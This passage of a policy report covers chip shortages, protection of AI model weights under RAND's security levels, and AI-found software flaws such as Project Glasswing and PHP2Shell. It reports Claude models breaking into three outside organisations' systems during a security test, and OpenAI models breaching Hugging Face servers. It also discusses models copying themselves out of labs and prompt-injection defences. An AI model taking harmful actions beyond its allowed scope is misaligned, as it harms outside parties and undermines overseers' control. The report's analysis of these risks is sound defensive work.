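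Old PCs can still receive security patches, however. Microsoft has extended its free security updates for Windows 10 to 12 October 2027, as James reports in *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year* (2026). Businesses must pay for the updates, at a price that doubles each year, and by October some users were switching to Windows 11 because of the cost, according to Hale's *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11* (2026).

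The delays and prices make some effect on security likely, but nobody appears to have measured it. There are no published counts of how many firewalls, medical devices or PCs stayed in use because of the shortage, or of how many attacks succeeded as a result.

### The Nexperia dispute

The car industry had a different chip shortage in autumn 2025, and AI demand did not cause it. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes diodes, transistors and other simple parts that control electric current, and a car may contain hundreds of them. It sells more than 100 billion a year for about $2 billion, or roughly two cents each. Nexperia makes many of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but it used to send about 70 per cent of its products to Dongguan in China for packaging, which turns a bare chip into a part that a factory can solder.

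Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, has owned Nexperia since 2019. The United States put Wingtech on its Entity List of restricted companies in December 2024, and on 29 September 2025 it extended such restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. He cited serious governance failures and a risk that Europe would lose important technology. At the request of other Nexperia managers, a Dutch court also suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng.

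On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts. Carmakers could not simply buy diodes elsewhere, because they have to test and approve each replacement. Honda stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, and cut production in the United States and Canada. Bosch, which supplies parts to carmakers, reduced working hours at its plant in Salzgitter, Germany.

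China began to exempt exports for civilian use after Presidents Trump and Xi met on 30 October, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. But by then Nexperia had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying that the Chinese subsidiary had not paid, and the company has remained split.

In a case brought by Wingtech, a Chinese court has since frozen about 2.14 billion yuan of assets and Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Nexperia has sued Wingtech in the Netherlands for an estimated $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

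On 11 November 2026 the Dutch court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business or face fines of up to €300 million. It also confirmed that the officials it had appointed to oversee Nexperia may look for new investors, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Those officials say that returning control to Wingtech would endanger Nexperia because of export controls in several countries. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports that Wingtech plans to appeal and that the company says the ruling has no effect in China. Meanwhile, Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

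### US measures on older Chinese chips

Older chips, also called legacy or mature chips, are made with long-established processes. Under US subsidy rules, processors and similar chips count as legacy if their features are 28 nanometres or larger. DDR5 memory is a current product, so the memory shortage and the Nexperia dispute concern different parts of the market.

The United States has mostly tried to limit China's role in older chips through trade and purchasing rules. It doubled its tariff on Chinese semiconductors from 25 to 50 per cent in January 2025. The tariff applies to chips imported separately, but many Chinese chips arrive inside finished products. The US Trade Representative began investigating China's older chips in December 2024. A year later it found that China's policies were unreasonable and harmed American commerce, but set the resulting additional tariff at zero until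 June 2027.

A December 2022 law will, from December 2027, bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese companies. Two of them, CXMT and YMTC, make memory. Apple wants permission to use Chinese memory in non-sensitive products to ease the shortage, but both companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with links to China's military. CSIS notes that the Pentagon removed them from the list in February 2026 and then reinstated them without explanation. Most forecasters expect memory to still be scarce when the purchasing ban begins. The ban may protect agencies from compromised parts, but it will leave them with fewer suppliers.

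### Whether AI made governments neglect older chips

The order of events does not support a simple story in which AI pushed older chips aside.

| Date | Measure | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | US CHIPS Act | Chip factories of all kinds |
| October 2022 | First US controls on AI chips | Advanced chips |
| November 2022 | Britain orders Nexperia to sell most of its Newport factory | Older chips |
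| December 2022 | US ban on federal purchases from three Chinese chip makers | Older chips and memory |
| September 2023 | European Chips Act takes effect | Chip factories of all kinds |
| December 2024 | US trade investigation | Older Chinese chips |
| September 2025 | Dutch intervention in Nexperia | Older chips |

Budgets give the claim more support. The CHIPS Act provided $39 billion for manufacturing incentives but reserved only $2 billion, about 5 per cent, for older chips. In 2024 the Commerce Department planned to spend about $28 billion on the most advanced chips. However, Congress chose the $2 billion figure before ChatGPT came out, and politicians also worried about Taiwan, the armed forces and the decline of American manufacturing.

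Advanced factories also cost far more to build, so an unequal split does not by itself show neglect of older chips. The department awarded up to $1.6 billion to Texas Instruments and up to $1.5 billion to GlobalFoundries, both of which mainly make older types of chip. Together, these awards exceed the reserved amount. Texas Instruments also expected $6 billion to $8 billion, several times its grant, from a technology-general tax credit, which applies to chip factories regardless of their technology.

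The European Chips Act is meant to mobilise €43 billion of public and private investment. Its largest planned project, an Intel factory in Magdeburg for advanced chips, collapsed in 2025. Germany is still giving about €5 billion to a factory in Dresden that will make chips for cars and industrial machines. But more wafer factories would not have solved the problem in the Nexperia dispute, because the company already made wafers in Europe and depended on China for packaging.

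Low margins explain this dependence better than AI does. When a part sells for two cents, a manufacturer has a strong reason to package it wherever that is cheapest, and few investors want to pay for a spare factory. The danger was already clear during the pandemic. In 2021, the consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that chip shortages would reduce car production by 7.7 million vehicles that year. Those shortages helped bring about both chips acts, but customers had less reason to pay for backup suppliers once parts were plentiful again.

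Trade politics explains much of the rest. The Nexperia dispute followed a general US restriction on Chinese-owned companies, and the export ban in that dispute eased after the US and Chinese presidents met. The zero tariff on older chips came less than two months after that meeting, when the US had reason to avoid a new dispute with China.

AI's effect on memory is much clearer, but it came through the market rather than through cuts to government programmes. Manufacturers moved capacity to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because AI companies paid more. AI demand is also helping to finance new factories. Micron raised its planned investment for its 2026 financial year from $18 billion to about $20 billion and brought forward its first new Idaho factory to mid-2027. It is also investing in a Virginia plant to keep supplying older memory to car and industrial companies. If demand for HBM falls,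 manufacturers could use much of the new capacity for ordinary memory, which would benefit other buyers.

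## Protecting AI model weights with general computer security

Rules on who may use a powerful model work only while its developer controls every copy. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted them online, where even people Meta turned down could download them.

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can block users, filter requests and correct its own mistakes. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's filters against bioweapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic could turn the filters back on because it still controlled the model, but it could not do so for a stolen copy.

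Someone who steals a model's weights also avoids the cost of training, which is most of the cost of a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, while a trained model could produce a thousand tokens for less than half a cent, or about 15 million words for $100.

A thief needs only a few chips to run a stolen model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes and fits in the memory of 16 H200 chips. Their combined TPP score is about 2 per cent of what a Chinese company can rent before the November 2026 export rule requires a licence. The export controls would limit how many people could use a stolen model at once, but they would not stop someone from running it.

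### RAND's five security levels

A duty to protect a model, such as the one in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, is hard to apply without knowing which attackers the developer has to stop. Most people in the field now specify this using a scale from RAND's report. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and lists 38 routes for stealing weights. It estimates which routes are feasible for each of five increasingly capable groups of attackers, and defines a security level (SL) for each group. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

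| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, a programme to detect insider threats |
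| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access |

Only five of the 38 routes to stealing model weights are AI-specific, such as tampering with machine-learning software or training an imitation on a model's answers. The other 33, which include stolen passwords, unpatched software, careless suppliers and bribed employees, are just as much a concern for a bank or a drug company. Counting routes does not show how dangerous each one is, and the experts were very uncertain about the AI-specific ones. But RAND concluded that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another, so a laboratory that solved all five AI-specific problems could still lose its weights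 through a bribed employee.

Most of the protections are general too. The first four levels of RAND's scale follow the four stages of a CISA guide to "zero trust", the practice of checking every user and device instead of trusting anyone already inside the network. SL3 adds a standard from NIST, the US standards agency, for contractors that hold sensitive government information. SL4 adds the strictest tier of FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use. SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that given to top-secret information. A laboratory that follows the scale therefore relies on public agencies to keep their general standards up to date.

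The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

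### What the laboratories say they meet

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 used RAND's security levels. It recommended SL2 for models with certain dangerous capabilities and SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations were for the industry and did not describe Google's own security.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard, which aims to protect weights against non-state attackers. The listed measures include limits on outgoing data, control over the software on employees' computers and a rule that two people must approve sensitive actions. RAND's SL3 is also meant to stop insiders, whereas Anthropic's policy at the time did not cover threats from employees with standing access to the systems that process weights. In February 2026 Anthropic still listed weight security among its safeguards for ASL-3 models. Anthropic's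 *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also lists weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by its own models.

Outsiders cannot easily check how well AI laboratories protect their model weights. In a talk titled *Security*, a co-drafter of a standard for SL5 noted that the laboratories' actual security levels are not public and could offer only a personal estimate. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed list of defences helps attackers, but it also means that governments and customers have to rely on the company's own claims.

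Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published that draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March. They work with a non-profit task force, and security officers at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed. The standard is meant to protect against an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to, which suggests that none was close in early 2026.

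### Two incidents in October 2026

Cathedral, a security startup, announced in late October that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic uses. Cathedral said the break-in took less than 12 hours and that the agents reached salary records and internal messages.

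Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards (Abdullahi, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, 2026). Anthropic added that it had detected some of the activity through its own monitoring before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day (AiSeek, *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours*, 2026).

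Both companies have an interest in their own version of events, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic's business depends on being trusted. But they agree on the main point, that the way in was ordinary software from another company. If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its business systems and its weights worked. The incident did not test how well the weights would withstand someone trying to steal them.

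In the other case, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a conference room television on 30 September. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI said it had used its own models to help trace the device, had fired the engineer and had "no indications" that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. The defence asked the public to withhold judgment, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), and Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

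A recorder can pick up a researcher explaining how to train a better model, though not terabytes of weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers such secrets and lists 44 routes by which they could leak. A company cannot lock these insights in one place as it can with weights, because some fit into a brief conversation or are visible on a screen. It can protect them as any company protects trade secrets, such as by searching meeting rooms for devices and controlling who can enter. The OpenAI conference room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. The company added one afterwards, and the FBI says the camera filmed the engineer checking behind the television.

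### What AI adds

Model weights are unusual among valuable secrets because the file is enormous and has to stay in use. Its size helps the defender by slowing theft. At one gigabit per second, sending 2 terabytes of weights takes about four and a half hours. If hardware limits all the server's outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the transfer takes 185 days, which gives a security team time to notice. At that limit, the server could still send about 40 answers of 500 words every second.

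Such a limit suits a model that only writes text. It is much less convenient for a model that makes video, or for a developer that trains a model across several data centres and has to move huge amounts of data between them. This may be why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about these limits. Some called them very useful and nearly free of side effects, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The draft SL5 standard would keep each group of machines with direct access to the weights in a single building. For any transfer above the limit, staff would have to carry the data on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this could make training across several sites infeasible.

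Model weights are harder to protect than an archive because they have to be available for every answer, so a company can't just encrypt them and put the key in a safe. Confidential computing partly solves this by keeping data encrypted until it is inside a protected part of the processor. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it, though it was not ready for full commercial use in mid-2024. It still had gaps in early 2026. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depended on a separate processor for part of this protection, and vendors did not claim that their commercial products could withstand physical attacks.

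A second difference is that AI agents can have access to a laboratory's systems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The models had been told to break into a machine on a fictional network, but an outside company had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. Fortune (2026) reports that two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusions, and that OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a test that month. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the Claude incidents both to "a failure of operational security" and to the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Better network settings would have prevented the three intrusions by Claude models, regardless of what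 the models were willing to do.

Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out of the laboratory as a kind of insider. Some defences against human insiders carry over, such as limiting each account's permissions and requiring two people to approve anything that involves the weights. Staff vetting and criminal prosecution do not, because a model has no former colleagues to interview and cannot be charged with a crime. The March draft leaves measures specific to misbehaving models to later versions.

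Outsiders can also manipulate a model, for example through prompt injection. The draft standard would therefore have laboratories hold all incoming data in a separate area until automatic checks clear it, with people reviewing anything flagged. It also acknowledges that the best available checks are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so laboratories still need access controls that limit what a manipulated model can do.

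Someone can copy much of a model's ability without access to the weights, by collecting its answers and training another model on them. WDBO reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described one such effort as "an industrial-scale, covert campaign". Securing the weights does not stop this kind of copying, so the developer has to spot suspicious customers, which would be easier if it knew who they were.

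### AI-specific standards or better security for every cloud provider

A government that wants to protect model weights could set a security standard for the few companies that train the most powerful models. It could also raise the minimum standard for all cloud providers, including those that store hospital records and run payrolls.

The AI-specific standard can require much more because it covers so few companies, and it can specify which attackers to plan for. RAND points out that flexible frameworks let organisations reach very different conclusions about how much security is enough, which matters more when a failure would hurt the public. But under a prescriptive standard, a security team may work through the list and miss problems particular to its company.

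The main drawback of securing model weights is slower research. Under the SL5 draft, engineers could not write and run code interactively on machines that hold the weights, and would have to test and sign every program first. Two authorised people would have to be present in the most sensitive areas, which would have no windows or wireless devices. The network would have no outside connections, so it could not serve ordinary customers. The draft is mainly for laboratories that use their best models for internal AI research. If only one company accepted these restrictions, it might fall behind its rivals, which is a reason for a government to impose them on every company. Governments may also have to help vet staff, because private employers' checks cannot match a state security clearance.

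A general standard would protect far more people, including small AI developers that rent their servers. RAND notes that organisations gain many protections by using modern cloud platforms, so improving those platforms helps customers who have no security team. But every customer would pay for the improvement. SL5 would be excessive for a payroll company, and a minimum that every provider could afford would fall well short of stopping a determined state. A general standard would also not cover the conference room at OpenAI, and it might not cover the makers of business software like the products in the Cathedral case.

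An AI-specific standard has a similar gap, because most of a laboratory's suppliers are not AI companies. Under the SL5 draft, laboratories would use contracts to pass security requirements down to suppliers and their subcontractors. That works if the laboratory is an important customer. A company that provides sales software to thousands of firms may refuse to change it for one of them, and a laboratory cannot fix the flaws in widely used software by itself.

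AI-specific and general security rules can be combined. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as an overlay on NIST's general catalogue of security controls, reproducing NIST's text and adding what SL5 requires. A government could do the same by setting something like SL2 for all cloud providers and adding stricter requirements for the most powerful models. The quality of the AI rules would then depend partly on how well NIST maintained the catalogue.

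This format makes relabelling easy to spot, because readers can tell old text from new. The effects on other security fields are less clear. Carry-over could occur if AI companies persuade chip makers to build better confidential computing, which a hospital could then use to process patient records on rented servers. As with the EU's product laws, displacement is most likely in staffing. RAND's upper levels require staff who have defended against foreign intelligence agencies, and water utilities and hospitals cannot match the salaries AI laboratories pay them.

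## Software flaws found by AI and the capacity to repair them

Much of the software on an AI laboratory's servers is open source, meaning anyone may read, use and change the code. Volunteers and small foundations maintain many of these projects, including some that banks and hospitals rely on.

In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. These partners use it to search their own software, while Anthropic uses it to scan open-source code. Within weeks, the model had found far more suspected flaws than people could check and repair. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak.

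### From discovery to installation

One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a library that secures connections for billions of devices. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an attacker could have used the flaw to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, and so set up a fake bank site that looked genuine.

Finding suspected software flaws with AI now takes less effort than checking them. An AI model reads the code and describes a suspected flaw, but it may be wrong. A security researcher then has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and check whether a fix already exists. Anthropic uses six outside firms for most of this work.

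Next, someone writes a private report to the project's maintainers. By convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. This delay gives users time to update before attackers learn about the flaw.

The maintainers have to write a patch that fixes the flaw without breaking the programs that depend on their code. The patch protects users only once it is installed. Cars, factory equipment and household devices contain wolfSSL, so each manufacturer has to build the new version into its own update, and owners have to install it. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new code to work out what the flaw was.

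### Anthropic's figures for May and November

By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. It rated 6,202 of them high or critical, the two most serious grades. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those, judged 1,587 to be real (90.6 per cent) and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical (62.4 per cent). Anthropic applied the 62.4 per cent rate to all 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws, which assumes that reviewers would confirm the unchecked flaws at the same rate as the checked ones.

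Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. The 530 included 175 that no reviewer had checked, because some maintainers had asked for reports straight away. Anthropic had another 827 confirmed flaws still to report.

Of the 1,596 flaws reported in 281 open-source projects, a total Coopersmith (2026) quoted at the time in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 97 had been patched, across all severity levels. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* wrongly reported that only 97 of more than 10,000 critical flaws in open-source projects had patches. The larger figure counts serious flaws that Anthropic's partners found in their own software. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own products without reporting the patches to Anthropic's dashboard, so its data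 can't be used to calculate a patch rate for the partners.

The patch rate was also lower because Glasswing was only 45 days old and many reports were recent. Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. If reports had gone out evenly over the 45 days and every patch had taken exactly 14 days, maintainers would have patched (45 − 14) ÷ 45, or 69 per cent of the flaws. They had actually patched 14 per cent. Perhaps most reports went out late, but the two-week average probably also leaves out slower cases that nobody had patched yet. Anthropic thought it was missing some patches released without a public notice, and accepted that maintainers were overloaded.

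The latest totals, from Anthropic (2026), are for 2 November and include flaws found by other Claude models.

| | Serious flaws, 22 May | All flaws, 22 May | All flaws, 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 14% | 6% | 12% |

The patch rate for all flaws doubled, but the backlog grew. Over those 164 days, Anthropic counted about 21 new reports and three new patches a day. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the 4,458 flaws still open in November, even if no new reports arrived. However, many of those reports may not need a patch, because 3,225 of the 5,087 were sent without an outside check.

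VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower figure of 217 fixed flaws, only 15 of them since September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) traces the difference to Anthropic's public ledger, where only 217 entries have the status "fixed". The 629 also include patches from maintainers who never answered the report. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its analysis with an advertisement.

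VulnCheck has better grounds for doubting Anthropic's claim that 94.2 per cent of findings are real. That rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms have reviewed, about 17 per cent of the total. The findings counted as real also include those that somebody had already reported and those that the maintainers see no reason to fix.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly numbered flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. This is weak evidence, because private reporting is meant to get flaws fixed before attackers can use them, so the number would also be low if Glasswing were working.

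### The load on maintainers

In May several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. By October the company's own reviewers were also struggling, having reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity".

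Anthropic's OSS Scanner service sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them, which removes a delay but leaves the checking to maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service only for projects that already keep up with confirmed serious flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that nearly 5,000 unchecked reports had already gone to maintainers who wanted every finding. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company later lowered its totals because many reported findings were duplicates of its own, so some maintainers had evidently been asked to look at the same flaw twice.

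Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a program that moves data across the internet and is part of a vast number of products. In May he spent hours checking five flaws that Mythos had marked as confirmed, and he found only one vulnerability, of low severity. By 6 November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine still needed assessment. Experts have examined curl's code for decades, so it may have fewer serious flaws left than most projects, but false reports about it take just as long to rule out.

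Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only if they are filed publicly. More people can help with a public report, but attackers can read it too.

The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, paused all its security work from 17 September to 6 October to give volunteers a rest. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, says no emergency came up during the pause. OpenJS still published 34 numbered flaws in September, its highest monthly total, all before the pause began.

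Better checking before a report goes out seems to help. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search that has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, each with a proof that maintainers can reproduce. He says 80 per cent now have a fix. He has a service to promote, and 15 projects are far easier to look after than 680. Still, the gap between 80 and 12 per cent is large enough to suggest that Anthropic would get more flaws repaired if it sent fewer reports and checked them all.

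### Numbering and describing flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that a hospital, for example, can tell whether a flaw it hears about is the same one its scanner found last week. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, runs the programme under a contract with the US government. In April 2025 MITRE warned that the contract would run out the next day. CISA extended it at the last moment for 11 months, and has since lost many of its staff.

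A CVE number gives little indication of how urgent a flaw is. The National Vulnerability Database, run by NIST, adds a severity score and a list of affected products, which security software uses to find vulnerable machines. NIST fell badly behind in early 2024. Since April 2026 it has analysed a narrower set of flaws, prioritising those that attackers already use and those in software that matters most to the federal government. It still lists the others, but they may have no score, so a small hospital, for example, may have to do the analysis itself or buy the data.

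Both problems began before Glasswing, so Mythos did not cause them. Anthropic also accounts for little of the present load. VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVE numbers published in 2026 by early November, more than twice the total for 2024, and the 442 credited to Anthropic are about 0.5 per cent of them. Others also use AI to look for flaws, but there is no reliable count of how many they find.

GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code, is under the same pressure. It now takes weeks to review some security notices, according to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026). Projects that get their CVE numbers from GitHub may have to wait. PHP avoids this delay because it has assigned its own numbers since 2019.

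### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency patches for two related flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell. The first involved PHP's limit on the memory each website request may use. If a request reached the limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. On one common type of server, an attacker could exploit this to run programs without a password, even if the website's own code was secure.

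The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the memory problem to 2024. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency had paid for PHP's first outside security audit in years, and a developer noticed the first signs of the problem while fixing something else. Nobody could show how to exploit it, and every possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking older websites or forcing changes to many add-ons that other people maintain. The security team decided by consensus, few of its members understood that part of the code, and work kept stopping and restarting. The Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure".

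In July 2026 a security firm called Calif began an AI-assisted audit of PHP under an OpenAI programme. It reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz reported it on 24 August. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI says frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. A human developer had already noticed the problem two years earlier, but the AI-assisted work showed that it was exploitable, which persuaded the team to make it the top priority.

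The repair took 71 days, with several people working on it full time and eventually through weekends. On 20 October, two days before the planned disclosure, the flaws' CVE numbers began circulating online. The team brought the release forward, and a developer sent out the final changes at 6:30 a.m. after four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026).

Website operators then had to install the patches. Many spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to check that it had worked, as InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes. Some European governments took servers offline.

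Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several security companies saw attempts to use the flaws before the patches came out. Amazon recorded one attempt four days earlier, before the leak, so secrecy had probably already partly failed. Even so, Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concluded on 30 October that a wave of mass website hacks had been "largely averted".

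By December some people wondered whether the response had been excessive, a question Irei (2026) discusses in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. A quiet outcome could result from either fast patching or a small danger, so it cannot settle the question. But Calif's attack worked against a server with default settings, so it was reasonable to treat the flaws as an emergency.

Two days after the emergency patches, details of another serious PHP flaw became public, and the team was still preparing a fix on 19 November, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*. Attackers therefore had almost four weeks to study the unpatched flaw.

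Attention to AI brought PHP both more work and more help. From July to mid-October, its security team published 15 numbered flaws and closed 106 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI companies gave the team a free audit and access to restricted models, which it uses to test reported attacks and group reports with the same cause. This is carry-over, since the repairs protect every website that runs PHP. There may also be a little relabelling, since one of the PHP Foundation's staff has the title "AI Security Engineer in Residence", but the Foundation mainly credits him with better cooperation between its staff and the security team.

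### Restricting models and paying for repair

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on the grounds that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. If attackers lack a comparable tool, defenders have time to repair the flaws the model finds. The PHP team needed 71 days to make repairs after Calif's report, and an attacker with the same exploit in August could have spent those ten weeks breaking into websites.

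It is hard to know how much time a restriction gains. Three organisations found the PHP problem within a fortnight, so a fourth could have found it and not reported it. VulnCheck made the same point in June about the thousands of flaws in Anthropic's backlog. Anthropic expected many companies to have similar models soon.

Restricting access also keeps the model from defenders who lack the right contacts. The PHP project got access to Mythos mostly through its contacts at Alpha-Omega, a project that funds open-source security. A volunteer working alone on a small library is unlikely to have such contacts. According to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic has since widened access through a security product that lets more defenders use a later model, Claude Mythos 5, without opening the model itself to everyone.

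The extra time is useful only if people use it to repair flaws. At the rate from May to November, there would be about 1,200 patches a year for flaws that Anthropic reported, and almost four times that many reports were already waiting. More money for repair would raise that rate and would help no matter who found the flaw or how.

Anthropic has given $4 million to open-source security organisations and set up a fund with $35 million in credits for using Claude. The donations would pay about 27 engineers $150,000 each for one year, spread over hundreds of projects. The credits have a much higher nominal value, but they cannot pay maintainers' salaries, and if projects spend them on scanning, maintainers will have more reports to check. Governments can help with coordination, as the United States is trying to do with a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, but maintainers still have to do the repairs.

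PHP shows the value and the limits of funding. The Foundation says it could not have put several people on the problem full time without its sponsors' money. Yet the 2024 audit was also funded, and the problem it found went unrepaired for two years because the team could not agree on a fix. The security team is now moving to majority decisions, which require no extra funding and may help as much as hiring another engineer.

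Companies that use open-source code could also do more of the repair work. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component to report it to the maintainers and share any fix it has written. For example, a door-lock manufacturer that wrote a patch for wolfSSL would have to send it to wolfSSL's maintainers instead of fixing only its own product.

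If a government can pursue only one of the two policies, funding repair is the safer choice because it remains useful after similar models become widely available. Restriction does more good when the repair work is already staffed, as it was for PHP from August.

### Whether AI will write the patches

If models could repair flaws as fast as they find them, the shortage of maintainers would matter much less. There is some evidence that they can. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Companies using Claude Security, an Anthropic product that finds flaws and drafts repairs, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, or about 100 a day, compared with three a day for the open-source flaws.

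The Firefox figure shows that an organisation with paid engineers can keep up with a very large number of findings. The figure is much weaker evidence that AI can replace those engineers, because Anthropic does not say how many of the 271 patches a model wrote. The 2,100 patches are more direct evidence of that, but Anthropic does not report how serious the flaws were or how many patches later failed. It attributes much of the difference in speed to ownership, since a company can change its own code at once, while an outsider has to report a flaw privately and wait for a volunteer. A person also has to approve every patch that Claude Security drafts.

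Models will probably take over more of this work, since routine mistakes such as a missing length check often have short, obvious repairs that are easy to test. The PHP memory flaw was harder because each solution would have meant either breaking old websites or asking many add-on developers to change their code. A model could have drafted all the competing patches in an afternoon, but the team would still have had to choose between them.

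Faster patching also means more updates to install. CESNET's *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities*, a November bulletin from the Czech academic network, lists 204 fixes for the Chrome browser and 318 for business software from Atlassian. Chrome mostly updates itself, but a company that runs Atlassian's software on its own servers has to schedule downtime, install the new version and check that everything still works.

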